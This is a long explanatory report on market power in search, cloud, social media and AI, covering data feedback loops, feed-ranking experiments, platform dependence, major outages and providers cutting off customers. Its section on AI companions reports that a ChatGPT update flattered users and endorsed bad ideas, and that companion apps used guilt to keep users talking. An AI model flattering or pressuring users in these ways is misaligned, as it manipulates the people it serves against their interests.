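Since 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to give a company "strategic market status", which lets the CMA impose rules on the company without first proving that the company broke the law. In October 2025 it designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Its separate inquiry into cloud computing ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year, that fees for moving data out and technical differences discouraged switching, and that Microsoft's software licences put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. The group recommended that the CMA investigate whether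 to give Amazon and Microsoft the same status.

In the search case, the judge accepted that control of data had helped to protect a monopoly, but the wrongdoing he identified was in the contracts. In advertising, the wrongdoing was tying and rigged auction rules. In the cloud market, the CMA pointed mainly to how hard it is for customers to leave a provider. These findings don't establish how much of the leading companies' position is due to data.

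### The loop from users to data

According to one theory, dominant firms owe much of their position to data. When someone searches for a plumber and clicks on the fourth result, the click gives the search engine evidence about which plumber's page people want. With enough clicks, it can move that page to the top. Better results attract more users, who supply more clicks, and smaller competitors fall further behind.

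Whether this loop tips a market depends on how strong it is. Suppose a search engine gains 10 per cent more users, and their data improve the results enough to attract another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain approaches 20 per cent. If each round brought in more users than the last, growth would continue until the search engine had taken all its competitors' users. For that to happen, data must improve the product a lot, and users must notice the improvement and switch because of it.

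*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version of this argument, a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data make innovation cheaper. A small firm might invent something excellent, but the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain the lead. Investors who expect this don't fund the small firm, so the leader has little reason to innovate either. In this model, data can protect a monopoly even if the leader's product never gets much better.

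### How much does more data improve a product?

Economists call the improvement a product gets from more data its returns to data. In one of the earliest careful studies, Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and colleagues (2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts for individual products. The forecasts improved as Amazon observed a product for longer, but by less and less. Observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference. This counts against the idea that data always lead to more data, but sales forecasts are an internal tool, and shoppers do not choose a shop for the accuracy of its forecasts.

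Search is a better test, because users' clicks directly affect what other users see. Klein and colleagues ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. They took 5,000 queries that people had typed during one week of April 2020 and ran each through the same Cliqz algorithm with its full record of past clicks and with eleven smaller shares of that record, down to 0.1 per cent. They also collected results from Google and Bing, and hired nearly 600 people to rate a sample of all the results without knowing which engine had produced them.

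For popular queries, Cliqz needed about a fifth of its data to produce its best results, and the raters liked them about as much as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. People typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic.

When the researchers cut the data, they rounded click counts down, so a link with a single past click vanished at even a 10 per cent cut. That could exaggerate how quickly results for rare queries get worse. Klein and colleagues argue that their results, if anything, understate the effect, because a real search engine with less data would also train a worse algorithm and have noisier counts. They also cite an experiment in China, in which a small search engine lost access to the market leader's data and clicks on its search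 suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but Klein and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether Cliqz, which closed down soon afterwards, would have caught up with Google if it had received Google's data.

Search quality may depend on data about each user as well as data about each query. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, studied about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Among queries that began the month with a 25 per cent success rate and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if users had relatively long histories with Yahoo, and by about 4.8 points if they had short ones. A plausible reason is that a click is more informative when the engine has data on who is clicking. If birdwatchers and builders both search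 for "crane", an engine that can distinguish them can learn which results suit each group.

This matters for the argument about diminishing returns because, even if each extra search adds less than the one before, a company that knows more about its users gets more out of every search. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), Schäfer and Sapi warn that ignoring this could lead people to underestimate the advantages of scale. However, their evidence is observational, and frequent users may search for different things or be better at searching. The records also cover only one month on one search engine, sixteen years ago.

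The most direct estimate of what Google's data would be worth to a competitor comes from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To avoid mistaking a change in the users for an improvement in the results, they counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different page on top. The relationship was close to:

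click rate = a + b × log(number of past searches)

On a curve like this, every doubling of the data adds about the same amount. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from one search to 5,000 raises the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. If Bing had Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, a real but small improvement. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, as they acknowledge, and it extends a pattern found in new queries to much more popular ones.

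The findings for Bing and Cliqz conflict less than they seem to. Bing already has a lot of data, and Google's eightfold lead in American desktop search is only three doublings. A start-up with a thousandth of Google's data would be ten doublings behind. If the same curve held for so little data, the gap would be about 5 percentage points, plus whatever the start-up lost by knowing less about its users. Data therefore look like a much bigger obstacle to a new search engine than to Microsoft. Microsoft has told the European Commission that obtaining enough data is a significant barrier to entry, but as the owner of the second-largest search engine, it would be expected to argue this whether or not it was true.

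### Defaults, habit and what people believe about quality

Excellent data will not help a company win a market if people don't respond to better results. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they do with 2,354 American desktop users. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different offers.

Some participants in the experiment had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users chose Bing, so the effort of changing a setting explains very little of Google's share. Other participants could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent of the Google users in this group accepted. When they had to choose again after the two weeks, with no payment for either choice, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better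 than they had expected. Many Google users seem to have been rejecting Bing when they had hardly tried it.

A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterwards. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42 per cent of the people still using it said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back. People can therefore stay with a default either because they pay no attention to it or because they never learn that the alternative is tolerable.

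The researchers also secretly made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. People noticed and gave it lower ratings, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from no effect to a fall of about 9 points. This weakens the case for the simple version of the loop, because if reversing the results drives away so few people, the slight improvement Bing could get from Google's data would attract hardly any. But the result is not especially encouraging for competition, because a company whose users barely react to quality can let it slip without losing many of them.

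Allcott and colleagues put the pieces into a model of American desktop search and changed one thing at a time.

| Change in the model | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Everyone chooses actively and knows how good both are | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |
| Bing has Google's search and click data | 88.9% |

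In this model, access to data has no visible effect, but the default has a large one. Even if users had accurate beliefs and no inertia, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market because most people prefer it. Some of that preference may come from past data. Two decades of clicks could have helped make Google better and more famous, and its fame could now outlast that advantage. A two-month experiment measures what keeps the market concentrated now, but is poor evidence of how it became concentrated.

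There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid survey-takers, richer and better educated than the average American, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the authors had worked at Microsoft's research arm, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft also supplied the search logs. Still, offering people real choices over two months provides much stronger evidence than asking them why they use Google.

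### Scale and computing power

Some advantages of size have little to do with personal data. A search engine must copy and index billions of web pages before it can answer queries, and this costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. A social network can hold on to people whose friends all use it, even if it deletes its records of what they watched.

Cloud computing is the clearest case of concentration without a data loop. Providers store enormous amounts of customer data, but contracts and encryption often stop them from learning from it. The largest providers' advantages come from their data centres, which cost billions of dollars to build, their range of services, and customers who would have to rewrite software to leave.

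A new company could enter the market for AI assistants without users' records, but probably not without a great deal of money and hardware. Google had a search engine, a phone operating system and a record of what billions of people had clicked on. OpenAI had none of these when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet ChatGPT became the leading assistant. OpenAI trained its model largely on text from the public web and paid for computing power with billions of dollars from Microsoft.

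Data may still become important. An assistant that remembers two years of someone's conversations may give that person better answers than a competitor without that history, much as Yahoo's searches improved faster with longer user histories. This advantage would make users reluctant to leave, even if their remembered conversations did nothing to improve the assistant for anyone else. Another likely source of Google's recent gains with Gemini is its ability to put the assistant into a search engine, a browser and a phone system that people already use.

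### What market share does not measure

Unlike shares of sales, shares of data can add up to more than 100 per cent, because two companies can hold the same record. Suppose ten brokers have equal sales, and each holds the address and movements of every adult in a country. The HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000, which looks competitive. Yet anyone who wants to find a particular person can buy the information from any of the ten, and closing nine of them would not protect that person. Competition may even weaken privacy, since a buyer whom one broker turns away can try another.

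How sensitive a record is doesn't depend on the size of the company that holds it. Vastaamo was a Finnish psychotherapy company with a couple of dozen clinics, far too small to interest a competition authority. In 2020 an extortionist who had stolen its files wrote to patients individually, demanding about €200 in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private. The stolen database held the records of roughly 33,000 people. A supermarket chain with thirty million customers would hold many more records, but they could probably be used to frighten far fewer people.

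Large sales can also overstate what a company knows. A cloud provider with a third of the market may host a hospital's files without being able to decrypt them, so its share is better evidence that it could cut off customers than that it can see their data. An HHI for a single market also does not show that the same company owns the leading search engine, browser and mobile operating system. Schaefer and Sapi suggest that combining a company's data on a user from several services might be extremely valuable, and its share of any one market would not capture that value.

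Some researchers have tried to measure a platform's influence directly, without first defining a market. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Measuring performative power of online search* describes performative power as how much a platform can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. For a search engine, this is how much web traffic it can redirect by rearranging its results. The researchers built a browser extension to reorder people's search results, and recorded where people clicked. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports that position mattered more for queries with many possible results. This is expected, since someone looking for their bank's login page will scroll down to find it, while someone looking for shoes may take whatever comes first.

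## Do engagement-driven platforms make people dependent on them?

Social media companies also influence people by deciding what they see first. Most use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply or keep watching. Critics blame it for making people dependent on the platforms and for changing their politics. Researchers have tested these claims by paying people to give up apps and by rearranging their feeds, and have mostly found real but modest effects.

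### How engagement ranking works

When a woman opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. Twitter, now X, published much of its code in 2023, and its system picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that she will like each post, reply to it, and so on. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest total first:

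score = (weight on likes × chance of a like) + (weight on replies × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose the posts a platform could show a user include a friend's wedding photo and a stranger's rant about immigration. She has a 20 per cent chance of liking the photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For the rant, the chances are 5 and 4 per cent. When ranking posts, the company gives likes a weight of 1, and it raises the weight on replies from 2 to 10.

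| Post | Score when a reply counts 2 | Score when a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Rant | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

The posts swap places in the ranking once a reply counts for more than five likes. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for 27 likes.

If she then replies to call the stranger an idiot, the software records a reply and predicts that she will answer more posts like his. Twitter's formula lowered the scores of posts that users seemed likely to report or hide, but someone who argues with a post may do neither. Her feed can therefore fill up with arguments even if nobody at the company wants that.

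### Habit, self-control and other people

People find apps hard to leave for different reasons. One is habit, where using an app today makes someone want it more tomorrow. Another is a self-control problem, where she spends longer on it than she would have chosen in advance. Someone with neither problem may stay because her friends arrange everything there. A few weeks away should weaken a habit, and a timer that locks the app can help with self-control, but neither will get her friends to make their plans elsewhere.

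In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit separately from self-control problems. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. These people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. So their use was partly habitual, but about two-thirds of the reduction disappeared when the payments stopped. People gave up nearly an hour a day for roughly $2.30, which suggests that they didn't value much of that hour very highly.

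To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, and most could not override their limits immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

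The best-known estimate in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, comes from a model. The model includes the habit that builds up when people overuse the apps for a long time, which raises the effect from 22 minutes a day to 48. This is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade. The estimated effect also varies widely between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, so just adding a timer to everyone's phone would probably have a smaller effect.

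In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The phone experiment can't show how much the design is to blame, because the researchers did not vary ranking, autoplay or endless scrolling. People may also spend longer on an app because it has improved. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest asking whether users would choose a feature in advance, since people who enjoy it will want more of it tomorrow, while people with a self-control problem will want less.

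### Leaving alone and leaving together

One obvious way to find out what keeps people on a platform is to pay them to leave it. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television or seeing friends and family. They became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. Their habit may have weakened, or they may have learned that life without Facebook was tolerable, as some Google users learned that Bing was.

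A far larger experiment followed in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the presidential election with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of a typical psychological intervention. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance after adjustment for the many outcomes tested.

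Participants spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. This is evidence against strong dependence on either service, at least among people willing to leave for $25 a week. However, they could still use WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta also owns, and their friends' accounts were still there when they came back.

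*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measures how much people's attachment to a platform depends on others using it. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their choices. When everyone else was staying, users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. When the researchers were also offering other students at the university money to leave, those amounts fell to $39 and $37.

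The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the respondent's own. TikTok users would now *pay* an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones if being left out is unpleasant. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, having it along with everyone else is worth minus $24 to the average user. Being the only one without it is $55 worse, or minus $79, so she keeps using the app even though she would pay for everyone to lose it.

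*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that 60 per cent of student TikTok users and 46 per cent of student Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave the app. The students did not feel this way about map apps, so their answers don't merely reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies. Still, only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the shares depend on the question. When asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. Many students probably do feel trapped into using apps they would prefer didn't exist, but the surveys are weak evidence of whether the share is a third or more than half.

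This kind of dependence is safer for the company than habit, which a user can overcome on her own. Still, $55 for four weeks is a modest price compared with what an Iranian bank lost when SWIFT cut it off.

### Does ranking change people's politics?

Ranking affects how long people spend on a platform. During the 2020 election campaign, Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation.

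Two related experiments with Meta had similar results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and another team removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes (Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*). Critics later pointed out in *Science* that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed in these experiments may have contained less of it than usual.

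The results from Twitter are less reassuring. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with. The audit measured users' reactions to particular posts, and those reactions could fade within minutes.

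In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules have longer-lasting effects on people. In summer 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts. Participants browsed normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved the posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

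Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party about 2 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, but this makes it sound more lasting than their evidence allows, because the final survey took place right after the experiment. The true effect could also be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimate. The company would apparently have lost little by showing fewer hostile posts, since the researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

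The latest of these experiments, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed moved opinions to the right among people who had used the chronological one. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change. Switching to the chronological feed had no such effects on people who had used the ranked one.

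Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The ranking showed people more posts by conservative activists, and people chose to follow some of them and kept following them afterwards. Meta's users had likewise used ranked feeds for years before researchers removed the ranking. The difference may also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently from everyone else. Gauthier's team adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not adjust for personality, and the result is based on only about 1,200 people. The tilt also does not prove that X's owner, Elon Musk, ordered it, since an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

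### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Opinions about a current investigation can change in seven weeks, but people rarely switch parties that quickly. The treatments also differed. Piccardi's team removed little besides hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed on Facebook reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the two changes may have partly cancelled out. Quitting a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which could explain why quitting has affected politics when a new feed order did not. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2024) reports that leaving Facebook or Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment reduced political participation, mostly online.

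A short experiment can understate or overstate a feed's effects. A week may be too short for a new feed to change whom people follow, and a survey taken the next day may record a mood that soon passes.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. A company that changes its ranking weights changes them for everyone, including the people who write the posts. Facebook did this in 2018, when it began to give more weight to comments and reshares. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, European political parties complained that they now had to post more negative messages to reach people. An experiment on a few thousand readers cannot detect that effect, so the small effects they found may understate what a platform's owner could do. Even the measured shifts of around five points on particular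 issues would be useful to someone who controlled the weights, though they fall far short of controlling how people vote.

### AI companions and assistants

Companies can train AI companions on users' reactions, even though companions have no list of posts to rank. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companions can also press people to stay. Researchers at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the apps responded to more than a third with guilt, hints about what the user would miss, or similar pressure. In their experiments, such replies kept people talking longer.

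It is harder to establish whether chatbots make people lonely. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The people who used it most were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomised only whether participants typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have wanted to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

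Trials that assign people to a companion have more mixed results. The Harvard group found that people felt less lonely after talking to one, and that this effect continued over a week of daily use. In a larger British trial, published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. Over a month, people enjoyed the conversations less but showed more signs of attachment, and their emotional health did not measurably improve. A companion may therefore relieve loneliness in the short term without improving emotional health over a month. None of these trials tested whether attached users would act against their own interests when a companion prompted them to, which would be closer to leverage.

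Strong attachment to ChatGPT appears to be rare, but it has so many users that even a small share is a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. These users can also put pressure on the company. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some people protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day.

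## How much do institutions depend on a few providers?

Leaving a service is usually harder for an institution than for a person. A student who deletes TikTok loses some entertainment, but a hospital that loses its computers may have to send patients elsewhere. Outages give a rough measure of this dependence because they show what stops without the service and how long it takes to find a workaround. They are weaker evidence of a provider's leverage, since most are accidents that benefit nobody.

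### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows customers a routine file of new rules for detecting attacks. One rule needed 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing piece, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

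CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing usually couldn't stay online long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines often needed a 48-digit recovery key first. Six days later, about 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again.

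Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, which tend to buy expensive security software. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other airlines with the same problem recovered sooner, so Delta's own systems probably caused some of the damage.

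### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 many programs lost contact with DynamoDB, a database at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Amazon used several copies of an automatic program to keep the database's entry up to date. One copy fell behind and replaced the current entry with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old entry because it was out of date. This left the address blank, so programs couldn't find the database even though it still worked.

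Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual servers, which relied on the database, had a backlog it could not clear, and full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours. Snapchat, Venmo, the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority all had problems. Customers who had a working copy of their service in another region could switch to it, but most others had to wait. Amazon could make the repair centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to fix computers one at a time.

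### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service was the first of several large systems to fail in November 2026. In July the company had updated its gateway servers, through which users connect to their mailboxes. It had tested the update mainly on weaker hardware and missed a defect that could freeze newer machines under heavy load, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect was triggered on 12 November when some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. As servers froze, traffic moved automatically to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding.

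365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that most users could not reach their mailboxes and that the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, and the usual tools for undoing a recent change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to write a new update and bring the servers back in batches. Nobody lost stored email, and Teams chats kept working for most people. However, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Exchange Online, the email service, is too large for Microsoft to move to a different gateway.

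On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that a new router in Arkansas had overloaded older parts of the air traffic network with thousands of connection attempts. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, sometimes on both the primary and backup lines. Traffic resumed nearly five hours after the trouble began, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The FAA stopped installing the new routers, and its contractor L3Harris added temporary protections and asked the manufacturer to change the software.

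*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks had trouble reaching their accounts the following Monday. A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down on Tuesday and appeared to be working again by Friday, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outage to repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

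### Did hurried patching cause them?

AI systems now find security flaws so quickly that organisations struggle to install the updates that fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Engineers who need to install a fix within hours may not have time to test whether it breaks anything.

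Government witnesses told Congress on 18 November that patching had contributed to the outages and that they had no evidence of an attack. Clayton also testified that the incidents were unrelated. Several lawmakers said that AI had found the flaws, but the witnesses did not, according to Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

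Hurried patching is a good explanation for the NSA outage and a plausible one for the banks' failures, although banks have an incentive to blame urgent patches rather than their own carelessness. It is a poor explanation for the two failures with the most detailed public accounts, because Microsoft's faulty update had been running for more than three months and the FAA was replacing old equipment.

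The pressure to patch could still make unrelated institutions fail in the same week. When a flaw in PHP or another common component becomes public, everyone who uses it has to rush to patch it at the same time, even if they share no provider. Some of that rush may be unnecessary, but defenders can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026.

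### When a provider cuts off a customer

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The sanctions generally barred American companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

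Both versions could be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one man lost his account. The public statements do not establish who disconnected him. Either way, the pressure came from the American government, as it did when SWIFT cut off Iran's banks. The court kept working, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package.

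The case of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, is less disputed. In July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara, Microsoft cut off the refiner's staff from their email and Teams accounts. EU sanctions do not bind companies in India. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

Ukraine's army depends much more heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, because no other network offers comparable coverage and capacity at the front. This private company has decided which military operations its service would support. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also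 ordered a shutdown in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian advance in 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

SpaceX can also apply such restrictions selectively. In February 2026, working with Ukraine's defence ministry, it limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, and Russian units using unregistered ones lost their connections. A year earlier, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. If it is right, the episode is the clearest example here of leverage, because Ukraine could expect to keep the service by agreeing to the negotiators' demand.

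### Why customers stay

A customer can reduce its dependence by moving to another provider, but the move itself is expensive. Economists call these expenses switching costs.

Incompatible data formats and software can make it hard for an institution to change providers. A company can easily copy its customer list out of Amazon's database, but programs written for that database may need rewriting before they work with another. Staff also have to learn new tools. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 city computers to the free operating system Linux, and in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows after complaints about compatibility. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had more success, moving over 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software in about six months in 2025.

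Contracts can delay a customer that has decided to leave a provider. The software company 37signals moved its applications off Amazon's servers in 2023, but a long storage contract kept its files with Amazon until 2025.

Fees for moving data out are often a small part of the cost of leaving a cloud provider, though they receive a lot of attention. In 2025 Amazon's standard rates started at 9 cents a gigabyte and fell to 5 cents for large volumes, so taking out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost about $54,000, less than a year's pay for one good programmer. Since 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have offered to waive the fee for customers who leave completely. A company that regularly copies data to a second provider may still have to pay, so the fee can discourage it from keeping a copy that would let it continue running during an outage.

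### One flaw, many victims

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), by seven security researchers led by Dan Geer, compared the world's reliance on Windows to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Windows ran more than 90 per cent of personal computers, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it on almost all of them. The paper also argued that Microsoft had tied its products together to keep customers, and that the extra complexity created more flaws. A trade group whose members competed with Microsoft published the paper, but that doesn't undermine its central argument.

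The risk of relying on a few providers depends on how failures are distributed, as well as how many there are. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of being offline on any given day. On average, one will be offline, whether they share a system or have independent ones. If their systems are independent, usually no more than one or two are offline at once, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If they share a system, all 100 go offline together on one day in a hundred.

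If harm rises in proportion to the number of hospitals offline, the two arrangements are equally bad. But if harm rises with the square of that number, because neighbours can no longer help, the average daily harm is:

shared system: 0.01 × 100² = 100

independent systems: 0.99 + 1² = 1.99

The second line is the variance of the number offline plus the square of its average. Under these assumptions, a shared system would have to fail about fifty times less often to be as safe as separate systems. The square is only an illustration of how harm might rise with the number offline, but the disagreement over monocultures depends largely on how steep that rise is and how much more reliable a large provider is.

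### Are large providers safer?

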